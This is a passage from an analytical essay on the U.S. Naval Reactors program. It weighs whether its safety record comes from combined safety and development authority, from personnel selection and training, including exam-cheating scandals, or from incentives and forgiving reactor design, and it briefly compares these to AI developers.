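At headquarters, the cognizant engineer for valves asks several sections for comments and decides whether to approve the change. He then writes the reply as a finished letter and circulates it, which the staff call "tissuing." He lists the people who must concur and those who will only get a copy. A pink copy goes to the director, who can hold any letter until the author, usually with his section head, has cleared it with him.

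A safety objection could most easily be lost when the author draws up those lists. The reactor safety section gets involved when he recognizes that his action affects safety, and even then he may only send it a copy. An engineer who thinks of the new seal as a way to reduce maintenance might leave the section out. His colleagues can correct him, since anyone who gets a copy can ask for more names on the concurrence list, and project officers must watch for missing names. The director might also spot the problem on his pink copy. But if nobody connects the seal with a leak, no one will object. A separate regulator who saw only changes the developer had flagged as safety matters would miss the problem too.

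Suppose the safety section is on the concurrence list. Everyone who concurs has to be satisfied that the change is sound in his own field and also suitable overall, so a materials specialist can't approve the seal and ignore the closing time. The safety engineer does the calculation and refuses to concur, which keeps the letter from going out. He and the author try to reach agreement, and then their section heads may try. If they all fail, whoever disagrees writes a dissent. The director hears both sides and can order more analysis or decide himself.

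According to NASA, the safety section has an equal voice and no special veto. In practice, any section on the concurrence list can hold up a letter until the director rules, which amounts to a veto over everyone except him. Unlike an outside regulator, though, the safety section can't keep objecting once the director has ruled, because the process offers no further appeal. The head of the safety section has no equipment to deliver and is relatively free of cost pressure, but he works for the director, who is under that pressure.

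Suppose instead that the director orders tests, and the engineers decide to keep the new seal but add a stronger spring that brings the closing time back to six seconds. The author must then go back to everyone who has already concurred and point out what changed, or circulate a new letter with a new pink copy. Otherwise the letter could carry the materials section's signature even though the section had never examined the spring.

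If the change affects how crews use the valve, a section that includes sailors on shore duty reviews it, and headquarters may have the fleet test the new procedure under controlled conditions. The laboratories and shipyards that receive the final letter should still raise any technical objections and can ask headquarters to reconsider, but they can't overrule it.

Objections take effect faster once work on the ship begins. Field representatives at a shipyard can visit any of the three daily shifts unannounced and immediately stop an unsafe operation. If a field representative has a training reactor shut down, its operators need the director's agreement to restart it. On a new ship, representatives of the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the designing laboratory form a joint test group. Its decisions must be unanimous, and its members can halt a test that looks unsafe. The director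 personally authorizes the first chain reaction.

These powers mostly concern how people carry out the work. If a field representative saw workers install the approved valve correctly but doubted its design, he would have to take that doubt to headquarters. He would have little trouble getting a hearing, because heads of field offices write to the director every two weeks and talk with him privately at least that often.

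At sea, the submarine's captain writes to the director every quarter. If the valve sticks, the crew must report it even if no harm results, because the program requires reports of any departure from expected performance. The people involved meet quickly to establish what happened, without assigning blame. They classify the causes as procedures, material, personnel or design. The crew then proposes a way to prevent a recurrence, and headquarters reviews the proposal.

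Naval Reactors grades these problems by seriousness. The captain has to report an "incident" directly to the director. A near miss typically gets a formal management review, and the ship or shipyard deals with most smaller deficiencies itself. The idea is that working on small problems prevents large ones. That is plausible when both have the same causes, but this approach would not help much against a rare failure that has no minor form.

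Later, the engineer responsible for the valve requirement may join an audit of the shipyard that installed the valve. Naval Reactors prefers this to sending professional auditors with checklists, because he can see whether the requirement makes sense to the people who have to meet it. But he may be slow to conclude that his own requirement was a mistake, so the program trades some independence for knowledge. The shipyard has to assess itself before the audit team arrives, and the team criticizes it for any problem the self-assessment missed.

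Congressional auditors who examined the laboratories around 1990 found evidence of a great deal of this checking. Field offices had carried out 919 formal audits there in three years, about six a week, and one laboratory had produced 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a single month. The auditors also read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 event reports from the land-based prototypes and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. NASA's team took these numbers as a sign of thoroughness. That seems right, since an organization hiding its problems would be unlikely to record so many trivial ones.

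### The limits of a single line of authority

All of this sends a lot of paper to one person. In 2003 the Navy had 82 nuclear-powered ships, so captains' quarterly letters alone would have numbered more than 300 a year. The director also received the letters from field offices and contractors, the pink copies and every event report. Nobody could read all of it with equal care, but the duplication makes it hard for a subordinate to hide bad news, because the director would probably hear it from someone else.

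NASA gives no figures on how many dissents reach the director or how often he sides with the dissenter. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Managers are also responsible for having an issue examined critically when nobody objects. Officials in the program have described the remaining minority opinions as mostly very minor differences. Engineers may settle their serious disagreements earlier, or they may keep some of them to themselves, and an outsider can't tell which.

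NASA's Space Shuttle program weakens the case for crediting Naval Reactors' record to undivided authority, because it shows that putting one line of management in charge of both development and safety isn't enough to prevent disasters. The team concluded that Naval Reactors was organized more like the Shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, the Navy's program for preventing submarines from flooding. Under SUBSAFE, a chief engineer outside the individual projects sets the technical requirements. The Shuttle's program manager had full authority over engineering requirements, cost and schedule, and safety officials could object and appeal but had no veto. NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, five months before the team's report.

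The team also found large differences between the two programs. A failing reactor usually gives its operators more time than a failing Shuttle gives its crew, and Naval Reactors had far more operating experience to learn from. NASA set ambitious goals, expected some designs to fall short and had the program manager sign a waiver for each shortfall. Naval Reactors set requirements it thought people could meet and allowed as few departures as possible.

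When a requirement at Naval Reactors proves too strict, officials generally prefer to relax the requirement itself rather than grant a waiver. This keeps exceptions from piling up and makes the staff consider the rule as a whole. But it also lets the organization that would benefit from an exception loosen the rule instead, which is what critics of a combined mandate worry about. The concurrence process is the main protection against doing this too readily.

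The visitors called Naval Reactors "world-class," but they didn't recommend its single line of authority for the Shuttle. They suggested a stronger independent safety organization and an engineering authority outside the projects. They acknowledged that each additional independent veto appears to reduce the project manager's authority, and with it his accountability. Their preference is some evidence against copying Naval Reactors wholesale, but not strong evidence, because the NASA members came from the agency's safety office and were writing soon after the loss of *Columbia*. Both circumstances would have made independent safety staff look attractive.

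### Rickover as the final authority

The system needs a director who wants to hear objections. In principle, Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for opposing views, and to put important arguments in writing because weaknesses are easier to see on paper. But people were afraid of him. A submarine officer who counted himself among "Rickover's boys" wrote a foreword to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an authorized history. Even this admirer described a leader who demeaned his subordinates and relied on invective and fear. He added that anyone slow to learn that there was only one ultimate authority was likely to lose his job. An engineer with doubts about the valve would have had good reason to keep quiet.

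Fear also made people careful. According to the foreword, Rickover was intolerant of slipshod work and would tear out finished equipment on suspicion that something was wrong. His representatives at shipyards and factories, known as "Rickover's spies," wrote weekly reports meant only for him. A worker who considered hiding a bad weld had to expect Rickover to find out. This fear was most dangerous when Rickover was wrong, because his temper discouraged people from telling him.

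Rickover also had a strong personal reason to avoid an accident. He had made many enemies in the Navy, and according to the foreword, even a small accident would have given them an excuse to remove him. This partly answers the standard objection, since a late ship was less likely to end his career than a damaged core. But this incentive came from his enemies as much as from holding both jobs, and a popular director might feel it less.

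Rickover's long tenure showed another weakness. The foreword describes him as eliminating each potential successor as soon as one emerged and ignoring his own failing powers. The secretary of the Navy forced him out at 82. Rickover told a congressional committee that the secretary wanted his termination "within three to six months." Written dissent and concurrence can correct individual decisions, but they do little about a director whose judgment is declining. The eight-year term now limits that risk, though eight years is still a long time to have the wrong person in the job.

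In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman censured Rickover, who had retired, for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard built nuclear submarines. The gifts, which included jewelry, were worth more than $67,000 over 16 years. Rickover said that they had never influenced his decisions, and he had fought the company bitterly over its costs, so they may have had little effect. They still count seriously against the doctrine, because a regulator shouldn't take valuables from a company whose work he judges, and Rickover's office had no system for monitoring him as it monitored everyone else.

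### The record under his successors

The best reply to this is that Rickover left in 1982 and there were still no accidents. He told Congress in 1979 that his ships had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years, and he was then responsible for 153 reactors. Adding the time until he left and an allowance for the prototypes gives perhaps 2,400 reactor-years for his whole tenure. About 5,000 of the program's 7,600 reactor-years were therefore under his successors.

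By the rule of three, 5,000 accident-free reactor-years rule out an accident rate above roughly one per 1,700 reactor-years with 95 percent confidence. Rickover's years alone would rule out only rates above about one per 800. *Thresher* and *Scorpion* also sank during his tenure. So the record does not depend on Rickover being in charge, and his successors' part of it is stronger than his.

Rickover's successors inherited his plants, his requirements and a staff he had largely chosen. NASA's team found many of his management arrangements from the 1950s still in use two decades after he left. It may be that ordinary good managers can maintain such an organization but only someone like Rickover could have created it. The successors' record can't settle this question, which matters a great deal to anyone starting from nothing.

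Their record also can't show that the government reliably picks good directors. Seven people have followed Rickover. If each appointment had a one-in-ten chance of producing a director who let schedules override safety, the chance of seven good ones in a row would be 48 percent. If the chance of a bad choice were one in three, the chance of seven good ones would still be about 6 percent. The seven may not all have been good, either, since a poor director could easily finish his term without an accident, protected by design margins and requirements that earlier engineers had set.

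### What a separate regulator could also use

Most of these procedures don't depend on giving one organization both jobs.

| Practice | Could a separate regulator use it? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second laboratory | Yes | The regulator could hire the reviewers, making them more independent |
| Written dissent | Yes | The developer would have to hand over its internal objections |
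| Field staff who can stop work | Yes | Very little |
| Audits by the author of a requirement | Yes, if the regulator writes detailed requirements | The regulator would need many more engineers |
| Graded event reports | Yes | Staff might be less candid with an outsider |
| Concurrence by safety engineers | Only in part | The developer could keep it, but the regulator's own decision would stay separate |
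| Fixed fees for the laboratories, with no bonuses | No | Only a customer can normally choose these terms |
| One person's final decision on safety, cost and schedule | No | The regulator and the developer could reach a deadlock |

The companies that run the laboratories and buy the major components work for fixed fees. They earn no bonus for finishing early or cheaply, so they have less reason to cut corners. (Shipbuilding contracts do include incentives for cost and schedule.) A separate regulator couldn't normally impose such terms, but any customer who cares enough about safety could offer them, even one that doesn't also regulate safety.

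Candor is a weaker argument for the combined mandate than it may appear. Whether people report their mistakes probably depends more on how they are treated when they do than on whether the reports go to someone inside the organization. A captain might write more openly to an office that can fix a faulty valve than to one that can only penalize him, but Naval Reactors can also damage careers, and it often did so under Rickover.

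The combined mandate makes the most difference to the director's final decision. A separate regulator could reject a nine-second closing time, but it couldn't pay for the stronger spring or give the shipyard another month to fit it. The director can do all of that at once. In 2003, the staff spent about 36 hours evaluating a problem with an electrical circuit, restricted how crews could operate their plants and then developed a permanent repair. A well-informed regulator could have ordered the restriction just as quickly, but would then have had to wait for the developer's repair.

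It also helps to involve safety engineers from the start. They can ask for a faster valve while the valve is still a drawing, and NASA's team noted that the safety section doesn't impose new requirements after the fact. A separate regulator could attend early design meetings too, but it would later have to judge a design it had helped to shape. Alternatively, the developer could have its own safety engineers and also answer to an outside regulator. That would preserve most of what is described here and remove the director's power to overrule every safety objection. But the work would go more slowly, and Rickover would have said that nobody was fully responsible for it.

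Rickover would also have objected to the table. He told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering problems and who asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures. It didn't help, and Rickover thought this was because the admiral had wanted a checklist and didn't understand the problem. Rickover believed each element of his program depended on all the others. That may well be true, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, since its defenders can explain any failed imitation by saying the imitators left something out.

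Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the NRC, wrote to thank Rickover twelve days after the testimony. As the head of a separate regulator, Hendrie could not have adopted undivided responsibility without giving up his own role. He singled out the section on training operators as the most helpful.

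## Explanation two: the choice and training of people

A regulator such as Hendrie could adopt Rickover's training methods without taking over anyone's reactor program. If those methods explain the Navy's safety record, the combined mandate may have had little to do with it. On this view, reactors stay safe because the people who work on them are able, honest and very well trained, and the same people would do about as well if they were organized differently.

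Nobody can write a procedure for every failure, and a submarine carries no scientists or design engineers to consult, so the crew has to work out what the plant is doing. At Three Mile Island, operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water while the core was losing coolant. According to the Department of Energy, Rickover wanted his operators to understand why they took each step. The program has trained them that way since the first crew of *Nautilus* went to Bettis for instruction in July 1952.

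### Who gets in

By NASA's account, an officer candidate usually has a degree in engineering, the physical sciences or mathematics. At least two senior headquarters engineers interview each candidate. The director then interviews the candidate himself and makes the final decision. Rickover's interviews were notorious. By many accounts he seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs, so they kept sliding forward as they answered.

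Research on hiring has generally found that unstructured interviews predict performance poorly, so the director's interview may be less useful for picking good officers than the program believes. But because a director personally accepts every nuclear officer, the interview also makes it hard for him to blame the personnel office for a bad one.

Applicants for headquarters engineering jobs need particular technical courses and a minimum grade average. Three senior staff members interview them before the director does. Those he accepts commit to five years, including six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis. After five years, the program assesses them and offers the best a permanent place, as naval officers or civilians. This trial is probably a better filter than any interview, because their supervisors have seen them work. The technical requirement applies to all managers, including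 the director of public communications.

Enlisted sailors join straight from high school. They need good grades and high scores on special aptitude tests, and the director does not interview them.

The program's totals suggest that roughly four in five students qualify. Its schools trained about 3,000 students a year in 2003. The number of operators qualified since the program began rose from 107,000 that year to 158,000 at the end of 2024, or about 2,400 a year. The estimate assumes the schools kept training about 3,000 a year, and it is loose because class sizes change and the later total explicitly includes civilians. If it is about right, the program does much of its selecting before students arrive.

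### From recruit to qualified operator

After boot camp, an enlisted sailor goes to Nuclear Field "A" School in Charleston, South Carolina, for mathematics and hands-on work with equipment. The sailor then spends 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School studying thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiological fundamentals at a first-year college level. Officers skip "A" School and take a 24-week graduate-level course that also covers electrical engineering and reactor dynamics.

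Officers and enlisted sailors then spend another 24 weeks at a working reactor, either on a moored training ship in Charleston or at the prototype in New York. They stand watch under instruction and practice responding to emergencies, and they must all qualify there before they go to a ship.

That qualification does not carry over to the ship, where a new arrival has to show the crew that he or she knows that particular plant. Officers must later pass a comprehensive engineer's examination administered by headquarters, and anyone about to command a nuclear ship takes a further course there. In one part of the course, one instructor lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and another on picocuries, a unit a million trillion times smaller. The contrast is meant to teach future captains to take small problems seriously.

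Training continues at sea, with lectures, emergency drills and, on most ships, a written examination at least once a month. Every operator has to requalify every two years by passing a written test and sometimes an oral one. The captain, the executive officer and the engineer are exempt from requalifying, but they run the training and teach much of it.

Once a year, the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board comes aboard for the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination, which usually takes two or three days. The board has four to seven members, including one or two senior officers who have commanded a ship. The board oversees written tests for the whole engineering department, reads its records, questions selected sailors and watches the crew handle simulated emergencies. It also reads the crew's own reviews of mishaps too small to report to headquarters, to see whether the crew judges itself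 honestly.

The board reports both to the command above the ship and to Naval Reactors headquarters. Its members are from outside the ship but still part of the Navy, and they grade the crew against standards the director has set. They can tell the director that a captain runs his plant badly, but challenging the director's standards is not part of their job.

Failing the examination is probably very bad for a captain's career, since the results go to the people who decide his next assignment. There is little public evidence on this. In *SPAC Not Used*, a company blog post, Paradies (2007) guessed at the consequences for one captain whose crew had falsified records. Paradies is a veteran of the nuclear Navy but had no inside knowledge of the case.

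### Learning from Challenger

Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident of its own to teach from, so its courses cover Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. The most developed example of teaching from outside accidents is a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which the Knolls laboratory has offered since 1996. By May 2003, the laboratory had held 143 sessions for more than 5,000 people, or about 35 per session.

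*Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at the booster manufacturer had recommended against launching, but their managers overruled them. The seminar draws on a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because each flight with damaged rings had come back safely.

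Naval Reactors has particular reason to study this because a long clean record could make its own staff comfortable with small defects in the same way. An instructor explains how the joint failed and what happened in the days before the launch, then the group discusses what the engineers and managers could have done. One of the main lessons is that managers have to seek out minority opinions, which is also the purpose of the written dissents at headquarters.

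Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the session in May 2003, along with the team studying the program. *Columbia* had broken up three and a half months earlier, after managers again grew used to damage that earlier flights had survived. The seminar's effect on behavior is hard to judge, but Naval Reactors was at least regularly teaching the lessons of *Challenger* to people who had never worked on the Shuttle.

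### Hampton, Memphis and Charleston

Three cases show people who had come through this selection and training falsifying records or cheating on examinations.

The first involved the water that cools the reactor of the attack submarine USS *Hampton*. Sailors must test the water every day because it has to be very pure, and the wrong chemistry can corrode metal. In October 2007, a preliminary investigation found that the crew had skipped the tests for more than a month and falsified records to hide it, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. Other members of the submarine's squadron had discovered this in a routine examination. The Navy at first punished six sailors, and it removed the captain, Commander Michael Portland, because his oversight had not caught the problem, according to Associated Press' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after lapses*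 (2007).

Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating* reported in March 2008 that a fuller investigation found the crew had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006 and had also cheated on officers' advancement exams. The Navy disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, and both the captain and the chief engineer lost their jobs. Inspectors found no damage to the core.

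The admiral commanding submarines in the Pacific put much of the blame on Portland, who, he wrote, "set unachievable standards for his crew, was intolerant of failure and publicly berated personnel." The quotation comes from press coverage reproduced in *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer. The engineer thought some of the charges were excessive. He wrote that on most submarines it is nearly impossible to give senior people a requalification exam they haven't helped prepare or review.

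Navy leaders discovered cheating on USS *Memphis*, an attack submarine based in Connecticut, in November 2010, when they learned that an answer key was in a junior officer's email. Sailors had received answers by email before qualification exams, taken tests without a proctor and openly asked officers for the keys. The Navy relieved the captain, Commander Charles Maher, within two weeks. It did not accuse him of taking part, but it held him responsible for an environment that failed to uphold standards of integrity, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010).

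The Navy punished 13 people, about a tenth of the crew, and only three of them returned to the ship. The investigation report, covered in the Associated Press' *Exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*, described a crew that tolerated and even encouraged cheating. Investigators also faulted the exams. Some mechanical operators had cheated partly because the questions did not match the expected answers, and five of eight stopped using the answer keys once the tests were fixed. The investigators suggested requiring a proctor at every qualification exam, but the Navy let commanders decide which changes to make.

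The Charleston case was much larger. About 300 sailors worked as instructors at the training site. They had qualified once as students and again at sea, and they had to qualify a third time to run the training reactors. In early February 2014, one of them told superiors that colleagues were sharing answers to the written test for engineering watch supervisor, one of 11 positions on the team that runs a reactor.

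Someone had copied the master file of tests and answers from a Navy computer before 2007. Burns (2014) reported in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that the "Pencil Files" then circulated through personal email, disks and thumb drives. They held all 600 answers to five versions of the test, and a "Pencil Number" told each candidate which version to expect. Cheating was easy because the staff used the versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes.

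Investigators implicated 78 enlisted sailors. The director, Admiral John Richardson, removed 34 from the program and began discharging them from the Navy. He suspended the punishment of two others, who had played a minimal part, and cleared 32. The remaining ten, the suspected ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation that August. One officer received a verbal warning for weak oversight of the exams. Investigators blamed poor exam security and concluded that commanders had not been willfully blind. Richardson met each of the accused and heard repeatedly that they had seen little risk of getting caught and that the work had put them under stress.

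Captains at sea received harsher penalties than the officers at Charleston. Portland and Maher lost their commands for failing to notice what their crews were doing, while the verbal warning was the only reported action against an officer at a site where the cheating had lasted at least seven years. Officers rotate through such posts, so none of them had been in charge for the whole period. But the site belonged to Naval Reactors, and Richardson ordered the inquiry, decided the penalties and cleared 32 people whom his investigators had implicated. He may have been right about all of them, but with a separate regulator he would not have had to judge his own organization.

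### Did the system catch its faults or cause them?

Defenders of the program can point out that the Navy found all three cases, punished people severely and found no damage to a reactor. In another case, instructors at the nuclear "A" School caught two trainees who had reported false fitness scores, which led to an inquiry into boot camp. Navy Times' *RDCs pushed recruits to cheat on boot camp PT* (2015) reported that some boot camp instructors had encouraged recruits to cheat because the scores affected the instructors' own rankings.

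The program also tests candidates in three ways. At a briefing held by the Department of Defense (2014) the day after he learned of the Charleston cheating, Richardson said that besides passing the written test, candidates had to satisfy a three-person oral board and perform well on watch while an examiner observed. If each test independently stops four out of five unprepared candidates, only 0.8 percent get through all three. Without the written test, 4 percent get through, which is five times as many but still a small share. The Charleston cheaters had also already qualified twice elsewhere. However, the tests are less independent than this calculation assumes if the same small group of colleagues runs all of them.

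Critics can reply that pressure from the program led sailors to cheat and that its penalties led them to hide it. Low scores can get a sailor removed from a submarine and lower the whole crew's rating. Three former officers told the Associated Press that shortcuts like those on *Memphis* were common. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, who had served on USS *Hartford*, said he knew nobody aboard who could have passed one nuclear exam honestly on the first try. As an instructor in 2005, he also heard about cheating from members of about a dozen other crews. These are a few people's recollections, and one of them had a book out, so they can't establish how common cheating was.

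The Navy's figure is much lower. A Naval Reactors spokesman said in 2011 that, among 16,000 nuclear-trained personnel taking several exams a year, one or two cheating cases a year led to someone losing nuclear qualifications, and that most involved only a few sailors. But this figure includes only detected cases. At that rate, the program would have found seven to 14 cases from 2007 through 2013, while the Charleston ring went unnoticed. The ring may well have included as many cheaters as all the detected cases combined.

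The Navy also looked into claims of wider cheating and dismissed them. In December 2011 the commander of the Atlantic submarine force recommended closing one such complaint as unsubstantiated, according to the Associated Press' *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. Brownfield said that no investigator had contacted him. Admiral Kirkland Donald, then the director of Naval Reactors, had admitted in a September 2010 email to the Chief of Naval Operations that "occasional events" showed the problem was not solved. By the time the Navy dismissed the complaint, the Pencil Files had been circulating for at least four years.

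The way the ring came to light is also awkward for the program's defenders. The Navy's inspector general had been reviewing the nuclear examination and training process for about four months, at Richardson's request, when the sailor came forward. Richardson first attributed the report to the sailor's integrity, but investigators later concluded that news of cheating among Air Force missile officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, had made the sailor more afraid of getting caught. Bradley (2014) reported in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* that 32 people on the training ship had known of the scheme, and that seven of them said they kept quiet because they feared repercussions.

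In each of the three cases, the Navy's first count was too low. It rose from six people punished to 11 on *Hampton*, from ten suspects to 13 people punished on *Memphis*, and from an estimated 20–30 people to 78 implicated at Charleston. These increases suggest that supervisors knew little about what their subordinates were doing. They needn't mean that anyone was hiding the truth, since early counts often rise as investigators do more interviews.

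The evidence favors the critics on Charleston and is more mixed on the submarines. On *Hampton* an outside examination worked, although it took most of a year, and the captain's harshness seems to have caused much of the damage. At Charleston the program's checks failed for at least seven years. The program's rules for equipment failures may explain some of the difference. A sailor who reports a faulty valve has little reason to hide it, because the review avoids assigning blame, but one who admits that he once looked at an answer key can expect to lose his career. There are good reasons to be hard on dishonesty, but the severity gives everyone who has cheated a little, or watched others do it, a strong reason to stay silent. Richardson promised stronger ethics training and less pressure on the instructors, and the second seems more likely to help.

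None of the former officers who spoke to the Associated Press questioned the safety of the reactors. That is reassuring, but it also weakens the case that training explains the safety record. If people passed hard exams with stolen answers and then ran reactors for years without an accident, the exams may have tested things that operators did not need, as Brownfield claimed, or other safeguards may have made up for what the cheaters hadn't learned. Either way, the written exams can't explain much of the record.

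### Finding and keeping enough of them

The program also has to keep finding such people. It has about 16,000 nuclear-trained personnel, and about 2,400 more qualify each year. If its size is steady, it has to replace about one in seven of them annually, and the average person stays for less than seven years after qualifying. The headcount dates from 2011 to 2014, so today's figures could differ somewhat. The number of reactors should barely change over the next few years, so the need for operators is unlikely to fall much.

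Other employers also value the training these sailors receive, and some colleges give up to 77 hours of credit for it. The Department of Energy's brochure mentions generous entry bonuses, fast promotion and special duty pay, and it tells recruits that employers will seek them out after they leave. The extra pay suggests that too few qualified people would join and stay without it.

A shortage would also test the combined mandate, because the director who sets the academic standard for officers also has to get ships to sea. If he accepts a slightly weaker group to fill a gap, probably nobody will notice for years. If he keeps the standard, fewer people have to do the same work, and overworked staff have more reason to take shortcuts. An outside body that set the entry standard would not have to fill the crews, so it could maintain the standard more easily, though it might also be slower to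 see that exhaustion had become the greater danger.

### Careful selection elsewhere

The nuclear Navy's accidents are good evidence that selection is not enough. In 2005 the attack submarine USS *San Francisco* ran into an uncharted underwater mountain southeast of Guam. The collision heavily damaged the bow, McMichael reported in *Navy Times*, and the Navy punished several of the crew. The officers had gone through the same interviews, schools and engineer's examination as those on any other nuclear submarine. In May 2008 a fire broke out on the nuclear-powered aircraft carrier *George Washington*. In the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Fire That Occurred Onboard USS George Washington*, a reviewing officer faulted the captain for losing sight of deficiencies below decks. Most of a carrier's crew never attend nuclear power school, but the captain must complete the headquarters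 course for commanders.

If good people were the whole explanation, they should have been about as safe outside the reactor compartment as inside it. One could reply that their training concentrates on reactors, so a brilliant nuclear engineer may be an ordinary navigator. That is reasonable, but it would mean that training and procedures matter more than the choice of people. Unlike navigation near the ocean floor, the reactor plant also has wide design margins and a headquarters that looks into every departure from normal.

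Other organizations have chosen people just as carefully and had worse results. The Air Force screens the officers who stand watch over its nuclear missiles, yet the cheating investigation at Malmstrom implicated at least 92 of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating Alleged at Navy Nuclear Reactor School*. NASA could hire almost any engineer it wanted, but it still lost two shuttles. The Army and the Soviet navy also selected and trained their reactor crews, and both had reactor accidents.

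Selection alone can't keep a reactor safe. If one operator in 100 is badly prepared or dishonest, an 11-person watch team has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such person. If the rate is one in 20, the chance is 43 percent. Better selection and training can lower these numbers, but with thousands of operators standing watch around the clock, some unreliable person will often be at the controls. The plant has to stay safe when that happens, which depends on its design, the rest of the team and supervisors who notice the problem.

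Selection and training still probably deserve a substantial share of the credit. Operators who understand their plant can recover from failures that nobody foresaw, and design margins do little good if a crew misuses them. But most of this does not require a combined mandate. The NRC already tests and licenses civilian reactor operators, and it could demand longer training or more frequent examinations without designing reactors itself. A separate regulator would have the most trouble copying the Navy's practice at headquarters, where the director watches young engineers for five years and then keeps the best to make the program's technical decisions.

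## Explanation three: one mission, one customer and a technology that changes slowly

The third explanation is that Naval Reactors has less of a conflict of interest for strong technical leaders and well-chosen people to restrain. It makes one kind of product for one customer, it has no rival, and an accident would hurt it more than almost any delay. On this view, even a director who thought only of his office's interests would usually rule cautiously on safety. He would also be ruling on a reactor that tolerates mistakes and changes little from one ship to the next. If this is right, another organization could copy the combined mandate exactly and still have a much worse safety record.

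### Who gains from cutting a corner

In the earlier example, a submarine with a flawed weld is due to sail in six weeks, but the repair would take three months. A commercial 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, so a three-month shutdown would cost its owner some $86 million in revenue. Naval Reactors has no revenue to lose, and no competitor can sell the Navy a reactor in the meantime. An AI company that delays a model, by contrast, may lose customers to a rival.

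An idle submarine still costs the Navy money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the cost of supporting submarines and crews during maintenance delays at $3.4 billion over ten years (Peck, 2026, *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*). That is roughly $227,000 for each lost day. Most of this cost presumably falls on other parts of the Navy, so the director can order the weld repaired without paying for the idle ship. This makes it easier for him to be strict, perhaps stricter than the risk justifies.

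The main contractors also have little reason to hurry, because their fees are fixed. According to NASA, they had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts in 2003, which means the government repaid their allowable costs and added a fee set at the start. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million, for a fee of $6 million, and one of its engineers wants another $2 million of tests. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would pay for the tests out of its profit. Under a contract with a bonus for early delivery, it might lose the bonus. Under a fixed-fee contract, the government pays for the tests and the company still earns its $6 million, so it has no reason to skip them but also little reason to ask whether they are worth the money.

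The makers of key components typically had fixed-price contracts, so an extra test reduced their profit. To guard against skimping, Naval Reactors used hand-picked Defense Department inspectors who took technical direction from its field offices. It had only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, and many of them depended on the nuclear Navy for a large part of their business. A supplier in that position has a strong reason to keep the Navy's trust. But the Navy may have nowhere else to buy the part, which would weaken any threat to switch suppliers.

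Rickover saw this problem early. In the 1950s he kept a troubled reactor project going at Knolls, partly because he wanted a second source of water-cooled reactors besides Westinghouse. He also wanted laboratories with no other work to distract them. General Electric resisted this for years because it hoped to develop civilian reactors too. By 2003 both laboratories worked only for the naval program. According to Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, he tried to stop his representatives from becoming lenient by telling one of them not to dine with contractors or even let their dogs make friends.

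Elsewhere in the Department of Energy, officials were moving toward the opposite kind of contract in 2004, planning large financial rewards at nuclear weapons sites for finishing on schedule and within budget. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004), a technical report for the board that oversees those sites, warned that this could unintentionally weaken safety. It described a fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, at a site where workers had used a generic procedure for efficiency. The fire shows how a push for progress can lead people to skip a precaution, though it doesn't show that bonuses cause accidents.

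The Navy's crews have a more personal interest in safety, because they live beside the reactor and would be the first to suffer if a weld failed. They join a new ship years before its reactor starts and have a say in the design. But the crew of *Hampton* still skipped tests of their reactor's water. Bad water chemistry usually takes a long time to damage metal, and crew members typically stay two or three years, so most of the people responsible would have moved to other ships by then.

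The director has strong reasons to fear an accident. Foreign governments could close their ports to nuclear ships, and Congress could stop buying them. New Zealand has barred nuclear ships since the 1980s, even without an accident. Officials complain when a ship is late, but the director serves an eight-year term and will outlast many of them.

Even so, the director may be gone before a bad decision causes any harm. Suppose that, halfway through his term, he accepts a marginal part that adds the same small risk in each of the 32 years the submarines will serve. Only an eighth of that risk falls within the four years he has left. The engineers at headquarters may stay much longer, and NASA's team found that the program expects them to answer for their decisions throughout their careers. They probably have more reason than the director to care how the part performs in its twentieth year.

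### A plant that tolerates mistakes

A lenient decision also does less harm if the plant can tolerate it. Naval reactors largely regulate their own power (see the first section), and their designers add large margins and duplicate critical equipment. Admiral Bowman, the director in 2003, told his engineers to "expect the worst to happen." Several groups separately analyze the effects of too much power or too little cooling, so one group may catch a weakness that another missed.

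Designers also try to give operators time to respond and to back each other up. Suppose an operator makes a serious mistake in one emergency out of 100, and a colleague with a few minutes to look would catch nine out of ten such mistakes. An uncorrected mistake then happens once in 1,000 emergencies. Without time for the second look, uncorrected mistakes happen ten times as often.

Duplicate equipment helps only if the crew keeps all of it working. If each of two pumps has a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 times. If the ship sails with one pump broken, the chance of having no pump rises to one in 100. Naval Reactors therefore doesn't accept a working backup as an excuse to delay a repair.

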